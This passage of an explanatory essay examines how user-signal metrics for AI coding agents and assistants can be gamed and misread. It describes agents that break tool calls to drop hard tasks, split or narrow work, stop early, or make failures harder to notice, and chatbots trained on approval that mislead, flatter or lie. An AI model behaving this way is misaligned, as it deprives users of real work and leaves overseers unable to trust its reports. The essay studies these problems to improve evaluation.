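Discarding the examples would also inflate the measured success rate. Suppose the model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and completes 40 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, a success rate of 50%. If it breaks its calls on the hard tasks, only the easy ones remain in the data and its measured rate rises to 80%, although users get ten fewer finished tasks.

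Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt with even a 20% chance of success has a higher expected reward than a broken call. Cursor hasn't published how often the model made such calls or how much they affected users.

The same problem can arise whenever an agent can influence which data a company excludes. Discarding sessions during a power cut is harmless because the agent can't cause one. Timeouts and crashes are different because an agent can make them more likely by starting an enormous search or running out of memory. A company can reduce the risk by counting every task a user assigns and checking whether a new version produces more exclusions. But if every exclusion is penalized, a model might learn to avoid a useful tool that sometimes fails for reasons the model can't control.

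### Splitting, narrowing and stopping early

Agents can make their record look better in more ways than autocompletion models can, because they can change the size and scope of a task. Jackson and colleagues mention models that learn to split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. An agent could similarly split its work into artificially small pull requests.

Suppose a feature needs three routine changes and one difficult one. If the agent submits them in one pull request, there is a 50% chance that the team merges it. If the agent submits them separately, each routine change might have a 95% chance of being merged, while the difficult one still has a 50% chance. The expected merge rate rises from 50% to 84%, but the chance of merging the whole feature falls to 43% if the four decisions are independent.

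Splitting a large change is often good practice because people can review the parts more carefully. The company can't tell from the merge rate whether an agent is splitting work for this reason or avoiding the hard parts, so it also has to check whether users get the complete feature they asked for.

The agent can also narrow the task. If a user asks it to add a second currency to an online shop, it might change the displayed prices but leave out refunds, where mistakes are more likely. The user may keep every edit and discover the omission weeks later.

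Stopping early has a similar effect. If users accept an agent's first edit 90% of the time and its second 60% of the time, an agent scored by its average acceptance rate gets 90% for stopping after one edit and 75% for making both. Rewarding the total number of accepted edits would instead favour continuing.

### Which pull requests teams merge

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects by August 2025. The table shows the share that teams merged for each of four kinds of task.

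| Task | Claude | Copilot | Cursor | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 75% | 61% | 74% | 71% | 92% |
| New features | 57% | 38% | 60% | 54% | 81% |
| Bug fixes | 57% | 42% | 68% | 43% | 82% |
| Performance | 67% | 27% | 46% | 35% | 68% |

Claude's figure for performance comes from only three pull requests, but the difference between documentation and features is consistent across all five agents. If Devin worked only on documentation and features, and documentation rose from a quarter to three quarters of its pull requests, its merge rate would rise from 58% to 67% without any improvement in its work.

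But the mix of tasks doesn't explain the differences between agents. The published rates and counts imply that teams merged about 43% of Copilot's pull requests and 83% of Codex's. If Copilot had done Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%.

Tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty, and projects differ in how they review code. Rahman and colleagues found no recorded review comments on 98% of Codex's pull requests, so many teams may have made their decisions elsewhere. And if a user looks at an agent's code before it becomes a pull request and submits it only when she likes it, the acceptance rate leaves out the failures. In that case, the user has selected the successes, and the agent may have attempted every task she gave it.

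People also choose which tasks to give an agent. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that 76.8% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 82.8% of humans'. Both groups worked mostly on bug fixes and features, but agents did more documentation and testing, while humans did more build work and maintenance. The paper lists task selection as a possible cause of these differences but doesn't settle the question. If people give agents easier tasks, the gap in merge rates would be wider on equally difficult work.

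These choices can change over time. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), structured tasks such as automating builds had higher merge rates than implementing functions or adding language-model features, but the gap narrowed in the fourth quarter studied. The agents may have become better at hard tasks, or people may have learned which hard tasks to give them.

Merge rates by task type therefore show that an agent could benefit from choosing easy work, but not that agents do so. To find out, a company could randomly assign tasks from the same pool to an agent trained on user signals and one trained without them, then compare how much of each request they attempt. If the first agent left out more of the difficult parts, the users' choice of tasks couldn't explain the difference.

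### Review bots choose what to comment on

Agents that review code have more freedom to choose their work. A developer opens a pull request, and the agent decides which problems to raise. Companies often judge these agents by their resolution rate, the share of comments that developers resolve.

Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that developers resolved 36% to 43% of its review agent's comments on readability, bugs and maintainability, but a smaller share of its comments on design, which often call for broader changes. Atlassian describes focusing on the comments that developers act on as a way to work faster while human reviewers handle larger questions. This is sensible if the reviewers do handle those questions, but a high resolution rate doesn't show whether they did.

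The rate also depends on who receives the comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers addressed 16% of valid comments on newcomers' code and 3.3% of those on the most experienced contributors' code. A bot that split its comments equally between the two groups would have a rate of about 10%. It could raise that to 16% by commenting only on newcomers' code, even if the experienced contributors' code had serious bugs.

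*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 open-source projects. The strongest predictor of whether a comment was resolved was a code suggestion that the developer could apply directly. Such suggestions save developers work, but optimizing for resolution could also lead agents to favour problems with short, obvious fixes over those that require a redesign. Cursor has gone further by having an agent write and test fixes for the problems its reviewer finds, and teams merge over 35% of those fixes.

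Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, shows that a company can optimize a resolution rate without making the agent flag fewer bugs. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) describes 40 major experiments that raised the rate from 52% to over 70%. Over the same period, the average number of bugs flagged per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so the number of resolved bugs per pull request rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Bugbot did become too cautious when Cursor first gave it more freedom to investigate the code, and the company responded by telling it to flag more potential problems.

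These are Cursor's own figures, but they rule out the simplest explanation, that Bugbot raised its rate by making fewer comments. Bugbot could still have shifted towards easier bugs. Cursor also tests it on code changes in which people have marked the bugs. The company can then count the bugs Bugbot misses, because the total doesn't depend on which ones it flags.

Live reviews can also provide some of this information. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao describes how Bugbot derives new instructions from developers' replies and downvotes, and from problems it missed that human reviewers then raised. Replies and downvotes mostly teach Bugbot what not to say, but the human reviewers' comments can teach it to attempt something harder, as long as teams keep reviewing the code themselves.

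### Why published resolution rates disagree

Zhao also compares Bugbot with its competitors. The result looks very different from the one that Cynthia and colleagues obtained.

| Agent | Cursor's comparison | Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.1% | 67.2% |
| Copilot | 46.7% | 72.9% |
| Codex | 45.1% | 54.8% |

Cursor used a language model to judge whether the developer had addressed each comment by the time of the merge. Cynthia and colleagues counted discussions that someone had marked as resolved on GitHub. The two comparisons also covered different projects, so they don't show which method is more accurate.

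The agents' resolved comments also dealt with different kinds of problems. Functional defects accounted for 88% of Cursor's but 18% of Copilot's, which more often concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Developers can fix a sentence in the documentation quickly, so Copilot's higher rate in the independent study doesn't show that it is better at finding bugs.

Zhao treats Bugbot's unresolved comments as false positives, or reports of problems that don't exist. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the agent's suggestion was wrong in only 67. In 114, the developer accepted the advice but never marked the discussion as resolved, and in 25, the developer postponed the work. These discussions aren't typical, since developers left most unresolved comments unanswered, but they show that an unresolved comment can be correct. Penalizing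 all unresolved comments would discourage an agent from raising real problems that take time to fix.

A code review comment marked "Resolved" may not have led to a fix. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers at one company gave this label to 73.8% of a review bot's comments, with rates of 55% and 90% in two of its projects. The company required developers to choose a label, and the paper notes that some may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they hadn't acted on.

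Automated judges can make the same mistake. In *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit*, KemalY complained that Bugbot had cleared a comment although the problem remained. A reply on Cursor's forum acknowledged that the model sometimes does this even when the relevant code hasn't changed. It isn't clear whether this affects the published resolution rate. Kaplan reports that nearly all the judgments behind that rate were correct when Cursor checked them with its own developers.

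Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a cruder rule on artificial code histories with known bugs. The rule treated a comment as resolved once the lines it referred to had changed. When the problem was still present, the rule wrongly counted it as resolved 72.9% of the time. It can fail this way because a developer can reformat a line without fixing the bug. The 72.9% figure isn't an estimate for real products.

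## What happens when acceptance rate and the share of AI-written code become company targets?

Employees can distort a metric just as agents can, and they have a reason to do so when their employer makes it a target. Companies often quote the acceptance rate and the share of their code that AI writes. Both metrics began as ways to describe how people use a tool, but they are easily mistaken for measures of how much a company gets done.

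### How acceptance rate became a business metric

Acceptance rate is taken seriously partly because of early research at GitHub. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) surveyed users of Copilot's free preview on questions such as whether the tool made them more productive or less frustrated. The researchers matched about 2,000 responses to four weeks of each person's usage records.

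Of all the measures the researchers tried, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with how productive people felt. This surprised them, because they had expected a stronger correlation from measures of whether accepted code survived. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with perceived productivity. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be a useful template even if the programmer then rewrites it.

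But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's answers (0.24² ≈ 0.06). People can also feel more productive than they are. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Copilot users liked the tool but did not finish their tasks measurably faster.

The paper recommends acceptance rate for purposes such as comparing small changes to a model, but warns against "blindly optimizing for a proxy". For example, a company could raise the rate by cutting every suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. Copilot's users accepted 27 of every 100 suggestions. If they accepted both halves of those 27 and rejected the first half of the other 73, the rate would rise from 27% to 43% (54 out of 127), even though they had accepted the same code.

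Other companies adopted the metric partly because it was already in use. Meta judged its CodeCompose assistant by acceptance rate and by the share of code that came from it because earlier studies had used both, according to *AI-assisted code authoring at scale*, a newsletter from the developer analytics vendor DX. Meta's engineers accepted 22% of suggestions, and the accepted suggestions made up 8% of the code they wrote.

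Meta counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds. This is sensible, since nobody can judge a suggestion that disappears that quickly, but it raises the acceptance rate. If 25 suggestions disappeared sooner for every 100 that Meta counted, including them would lower CodeCompose's rate from 22% to under 18%. The gap between Copilot's 27% and CodeCompose's 22% therefore doesn't show which assistant was better.

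GitHub has since added measures such as retained characters, but its dashboards still show the acceptance rate for completions. For agents, GitHub reports the lines they change, counting additions and deletions. If an agent writes 100 lines, deletes them and writes 100 better ones, that counts as 300 changed lines, although the project has gained only 100.

### The headline shares of AI-written code

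In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*). The share reached 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic has published higher figures for its own code.

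| Company and date | Share | What the company says it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | Over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| Google, 2025 | 30% | New code that AI "helps generate" |
| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | New code that AI generated |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote |
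| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase that Claude wrote |

Google has described its figures in different ways, so they may not form a single series. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* quotes Pichai as saying in 2024 that engineers had "reviewed and accepted" the code. Google itself has also used the looser phrase "helps generate", which could include code that a person mostly wrote. Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, quotes a stricter version from Google's Paige Bailey, who counted code that had passed review and nobody had rolled back.

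The most exact definition of the share of AI-written code applies only to code completion. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divides the characters that engineers accept from AI by the sum of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. It isn't clear whether the headline figures use this formula. AI's share of Google's code has surely risen a lot since 2024, but some of the published increase could come from a change in how it is counted.

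Anthropic's two figures are also hard to compare. It gave the first in a June 2026 post, *When AI builds itself*, and the second in the filing for its stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also warns in the filing that outside parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so the figure also serves as advertising.

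*Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Business Standard, November 2026) gives another figure from the filing, that the average volume of code per engineer per day between July and September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If both figures count code in the same way and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024.

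Anthropic's engineers probably don't type that much more than they used to. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the remainder to be no larger than the 2024 total. The share may be that high, the two figures may count different things, or other automated tools may write much of the rest.

### One day's work, three different shares

The choice of definition can change the result even when everyone agrees on what happened. For example, suppose a developer types 100 lines and accepts 100 one-line completions, and her agent writes another 800 lines. She merges everything she typed or accepted, plus the 300 agent-written lines that are good enough.

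| Definition | AI-written lines | All lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines entered | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Lines merged | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Lines merged, counting only the agent as AI | 300 | 500 | 60% |

The first definition gives the highest share because it includes the 500 lines she threw away. A worse agent that needed 1,600 lines to produce the same 300 would raise the share to 94%.

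If she also pastes and merges 100 lines from another project, the AI share of merged lines falls from 80% to 67%, unless the company leaves pasted text out of the count, as Google Research does.

Some companies count whole pull requests instead of lines. At a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-made by April 2026. The researchers couldn't see how the company applied the label. If AI wrote half the lines in nine out of ten equally long pull requests, counting labeled pull requests would give an AI share of 90%, while counting lines would give 45%.

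Surveys introduce another definition. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts Google's figure with a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That share is lower than Google's despite the broader definition, but the survey covers different people in an earlier year and relies on their estimates.

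In October 2026, Pichai said the 75% figure is now "like meaningless" because AI influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. If AI influence is enough for code to count towards the share, the share is close to 100% and can hardly rise further.

### How targets reach employees

A published share of AI-written code can easily become a goal. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) also reported that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of the year.

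Other companies put the pressure on individual employees. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which makes software for online shops and called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. A rule like Coinbase's gives a developer a strong reason to use AI at least a little, whether or not it helps with her work.

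GitHub's per-user reports already give employers the records they need for a leaderboard or a performance review. GitHub leaves teams with fewer than five Copilot users out of its team reports, but an employer can still look up each of those people individually.

Ranking developers by acceptance rate would be unfair even if nobody tried to game it. Ziegler and colleagues found higher rates for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript, so a manager would partly be ranking people by programming language. Rates in the United States were also higher at weekends (23.5%) than during weekday working hours (21.2%), even though the version of Copilot was the same.

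Targets also differ in how easy they are to meet without doing anything useful. A developer can meet a target for using AI by sending a prompt and ignoring the answer. In the example above, she could raise the AI share of merged lines from 80% to 90% by asking the agent to write 50 of the 100 lines she would have typed, which may be reasonable. She could also reach 90% by merging another 500 lines of AI-written code that the project doesn't need.

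Merged pull requests are harder to fake because a colleague usually has to approve them. But if the colleague has the same target, both developers benefit from approving each other's work quickly.

### How accepting code to meet a target changes the signal

Imagine a developer who sees 100 suggestions and accepts only the 30 that are useful. Her employer then sets a target acceptance rate of 65%, so she also accepts 35 useless suggestions and deletes them a minute later.

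Her acceptance rate has more than doubled, though neither the assistant nor the code she commits has changed. An acceptance is now a much weaker sign that a suggestion is useful. Every suggestion she accepted before the target was useful, but now only 30 out of 65 (46%) are.

The target can also hide real differences between versions of the assistant. Without a target, her acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 40% if a better version made 40 useful suggestions out of 100 instead of 30. If she accepts just enough suggestions to meet her target, her rate is 65% with both versions.

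Training a model on her reactions would make the problem worse. Cursor's simplified reward for Tab is 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. When she rejected every useless suggestion, each one had a reward of −0.25. Once she accepts half of them, their average reward is 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, so training would encourage the model to make more of them.

Vendors often don't train on business customers' data, so an acceptance target is more likely to affect what a model learns when the employer is also the vendor. For example, a target at Microsoft could affect what Copilot learns from Microsoft's own employees.

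Checking whether accepted code survives would expose this developer, since she deletes the extra suggestions within a minute. But if she knew that the company checked after ten minutes, as GitHub did in one of its early measures, she could delete them after eleven. She could also leave the useless code in the project, which would pass the check and do more damage.

### A company that tried to double its output

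A study by He and colleagues examined what happened after a company announced such a target. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month.

The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company had reached its target in the tenth month.

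Not all of this increase came from AI. To estimate how much did, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew further as they used it more.

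The size of the effect is uncertain. Productive developers accumulate AI use faster, so some of the later growth may not be due to the tools. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate an effect that grows over time, however.

### Did the developers game the target?

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of files in each stayed the same. This suggests that developers weren't just splitting pull requests in two, which would be the simplest way to double their number. He and colleagues also argue that gaming would have started soon after the announcement, among all developers. Output rose by only about 10% then, and most of the gain came later, as people used AI more.

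I find the evidence against simple splitting fairly convincing, but it doesn't rule out subtler gaming. An agent may use more lines than a person for the same change, so a developer could turn a 35-line change into 122 lines and submit it as two pull requests of 61. Agents also make unnecessary pull requests easy to produce, and this kind of gaming would start when a developer adopted AI, not when the target was announced.

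Pull requests for new features rose by a factor of 2.1 and those for bug fixes by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests developers did not just add routine maintenance. He and colleagues sorted the pull requests mainly by title, though, and couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for bugs that AI had introduced.

Longer hours explain a small part of the gain. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The share of activity outside normal hours also rose, from 7% to 11%.

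He and colleagues conclude that the company's developers did not reach the target merely by gaming it. They add that none of their checks measures what the extra code achieved.

### A merge came to mean less

The target also changed how much a merge reveals about the code, even if nobody set out to cheat. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

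The company relied on automated reviewers to keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less often when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the number without such a comment roughly quadrupled.

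A merged pull request was therefore weaker evidence in April 2026 than in early 2025 that a person had examined the code. The company's chosen metric could not reflect this difference because it counted each merged pull request the same way in both periods.

The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-made pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages and hard-to-maintain code.

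The metric also left out the cost of the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending may still be worthwhile, since $856 is little compared with an engineer's salary, but a count of pull requests doesn't show whether it is.

The company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and didn't limit how much AI its developers could use. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

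### From more code to slightly more software

He et al. did not measure whether customers received more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

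The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools in the study: autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could truthfully report that its developers produce 17 times as much code or that they release 30% more software. Measures closer to the writing of code show larger gains.

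Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that still has to follow, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort. An elasticity this low means that more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. If both matter equally and each starts at 1, output in a model of this kind is

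output = ((code⁻³ + human effort⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because human effort hasn't changed. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why pushing staff to generate more code may achieve little once review is the bottleneck.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the records of 718 companies. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

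Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. A team that releases an update every Monday makes the same number of releases even if each contains twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where this problem matters less. They found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies build for their own use.

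### What adoption figures are good for

Usage figures are still useful. A company that pays for AI tools needs to know who uses them, and a team whose share of AI-written code jumps from 10% to 80% will probably need more time for reviews. He and colleagues could estimate the effect of AI only because logs from the company they studied showed when each developer started using it and how much they used it.

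The problem comes from treating adoption as a measure of productivity. An AI share of 90% could mean 90 lines out of 100 or 900 out of 1,000, and it doesn't show whether the code was worth writing. Spending on AI doesn't measure productivity either. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices its customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That growth shows how heavily the company relies on Claude but doesn't measure how much more it achieved.

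Google now prefers to quote other figures. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that in the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, its latest coding AI, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks fell by a third. Quoting both figures helps, because engineers who rushed out bad code to submit more changes would probably cause more rollbacks. But the figures miss faults that surface after the four weeks, and Mint notes that they don't show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

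Comparing heavy users with light users can also be misleading. GitHub's dashboard has an "adoption multiplier" meant to show the impact of deeper adoption by comparing how many pull requests engaged and passive Copilot users merge. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used AI. If keen developers merged 30 pull requests a month both before and after adopting Copilot, and everyone else merged 15, the multiplier would be 2 even though Copilot had made no difference.

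## Can an optimized signal still reveal failures?

A company that has trained its agent on user reactions, or set targets for them, may still want to use those reactions to detect the agent's failures. Rejected edits are easy to collect, and each one is a warning that something may be wrong. That warning is less reliable if the agent has learned to avoid rejection without doing better work, or if users have their own reasons to accept edits.

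### Rejection as a failure detector

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 200 of them. Users reject 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes, so they reject 120 failures and 80 successes, or 20% of all results. Of the 800 results they accept, 80 (10%) are failures.

The company then optimizes the agent to reduce rejections. The agent still fails at 200 tasks, but its failures are harder to notice, so users reject only 20% of the failed work. The overall rejection rate falls from 20% to 12%, while the share of accepted work that is faulty rises from 10% to 18%.

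A real improvement could have produced the same drop. If users still rejected 60% of failures and 10% of successes, a rejection rate of 12% would mean the agent failed at only 40 tasks.

| | Before | Failures harder to notice | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Failures rejected | 120 | 40 | 24 |
| Successes rejected | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Rejection rate | 20% | 12% | 12% |
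| Faulty results accepted | 80 | 160 | 16 |
| Faulty share of accepted work | 10% | 18% | 2% |

The company's dashboard shows only the rejection rate, so nobody can tell from it whether users are keeping 16 faulty results or 160.

In general, if *f* is the failure rate, *h* the share of failures that users reject and *a* the share of successes they reject, the rejection rate *R* is

*R* = *fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*

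and therefore

*f* = (*R* − *a*) / (*h* − *a*)

The company measures *R*, but it also needs *h* and *a* to calculate the failure rate, and optimization can change both. For example, an agent that fails at 10% of its tasks would also have a 12% rejection rate if users rejected 30% of its failures.

The optimized signal also responds less to new problems. If the failure rate rose from 20% to 25%, the rejection rate would rise by 2.5 percentage points before optimization, but by only 0.5 points once users reject just 20% of failures. The company would need about 16 times as many tasks to distinguish the smaller change from chance.

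### Lost recall, lost precision and changed meaning

Recall, the share of failures that users reject, falls from 60% to 20% in the example, so most failures no longer trigger a warning.

Precision, the share of rejections that are failures, falls from 60% to 33%, so a reviewer has to read three rejected sessions, on average, to find one failure. Low precision can also result from real improvement. If the agent had really improved, precision would have fallen further, to 20%, because most of the remaining rejections would be of good work.

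Optimization can also change what a signal means. Suppose the optimized agent admits 40 of its 200 failures, and these are the 40 that users reject. Among failures, a rejection now shows that the agent was honest. If the company trained it to admit 120 failures instead, the rejection rate would go back up to 20%. The dashboard would make the agent's work look worse, although the work was the same and its reports were more accurate.

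If users like a harmful behaviour, searching their complaints can find fewer cases of it than choosing sessions at random. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Those that a classifier had flagged for a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs, had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The paper suggests that people can adopt false beliefs this way without realizing it. These ratings are explicit and come from the minority of users who give them, but users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to show dissatisfaction implicitly either.

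Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the ordinary version and the most sycophantic one did not differ significantly, even though the two differed greatly in accuracy under pressure.

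This shows that a satisfaction score from everyday tasks can miss a serious weakness elsewhere. It isn't evidence that people failed to notice wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answer and the finished emails were similar in quality across versions.

### How many failures do users point out?

The 60% recall in the example may be too high. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. An AI model labelled 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

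The format explains much of this. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn to complain in. In longer conversations, half the failures were invisible. Users of coding agents also have more ways to react, since they can reject an edit or delete code without writing anything.

The study is large, but its labels may still be wrong. Two AI annotators agreed on 94% of cases, but they could have made the same mistakes. They also worked from lists of signals that AI models had found in each conversation, such as frustration or an acknowledged correction, because reading the transcripts directly led to more disagreement.

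Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the original messages. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The test supports the claim that newer models fail less, but it can't show whether people would have noticed the remaining failures, because no user ever saw these answers.

Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers, described earlier, measured the loss of recall directly. Evaluators rejected about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards.

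But bugs in that study make these figures unreliable. According to the review *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the training code showed the model only part of the text for roughly a third of the programming problems. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to check. When the reviewers gave the models the full stories in the reading task and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

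One comparison in the original study is still evidence that the reward matters. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. If those models had the same length limits, the limits alone can't explain the difference.

### Why an earlier validation doesn't carry over

A company could check its detector before optimizing the agent. In the example, experts might review 1,000 sessions and correctly find that users reject 60% of failures and 10% of successes. If users rejected 12% of sessions after optimization and the company still used those rates, it would calculate a failure rate of (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 4%, when the true rate would be 20%.

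The review was accurate, but it covered only the old agent's failures. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy stopped tracking the true reward once they optimized it, both in simulations of traffic and pandemic policy and in training a chatbot.

Meta's experience with hearts shows that a detector can pass a strong test and still miss a decline in quality. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score the responses of ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured in live A/B tests. The researchers concluded that the score could help decide which versions to release, since it would identify a version likely to receive fewer hearts.

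With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, assuming the versions are independent. Meta also hadn't directly trained any of them to earn hearts. The test therefore shows that the score could rank versions that differed for other reasons, which is easier than ranking versions trained to raise the score.

The score still predicted hearts fairly well after that training. It was 18% above the baseline for the moderate version and 33% above for the aggressive one, while the rate of hearts in live use rose by 10% and 28%. The comparison is rough because the scores aren't exact probabilities, but they put the three versions in the right order.

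The score failed to detect that the aggressive version was the least helpful. That version got the highest score and the most hearts, so a release rule based on hearts alone would have selected it. The 0.95 correlation is between predicted and actual hearts, and neither measures whether an answer is correct. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Similarly, A/B results for a GPT-4o update looked good shortly before OpenAI had to withdraw it.

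Detectors that don't rely on users can have this problem too. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. When earlier researchers tested the method on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code, it told bad programs from good ones almost perfectly. On the model Wen and colleagues trained, it did little better than chance.

### Manipulative models with ordinary test scores

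Users' reactions don't affect scores on standard benchmarks, which might make benchmarks a safer way to find harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity on the chatbots they had trained with simulated users.

One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user says she likes it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences, and software rates how offensive the results are.

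These tests barely detected the harm. Even when all the simulated users had rewarded manipulation, the chatbots' scores often stayed about the same as before training. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

The harmful behavior could carry over to new settings, as when the advice chatbot also lied about bookings, but the benchmark questions didn't reveal it.

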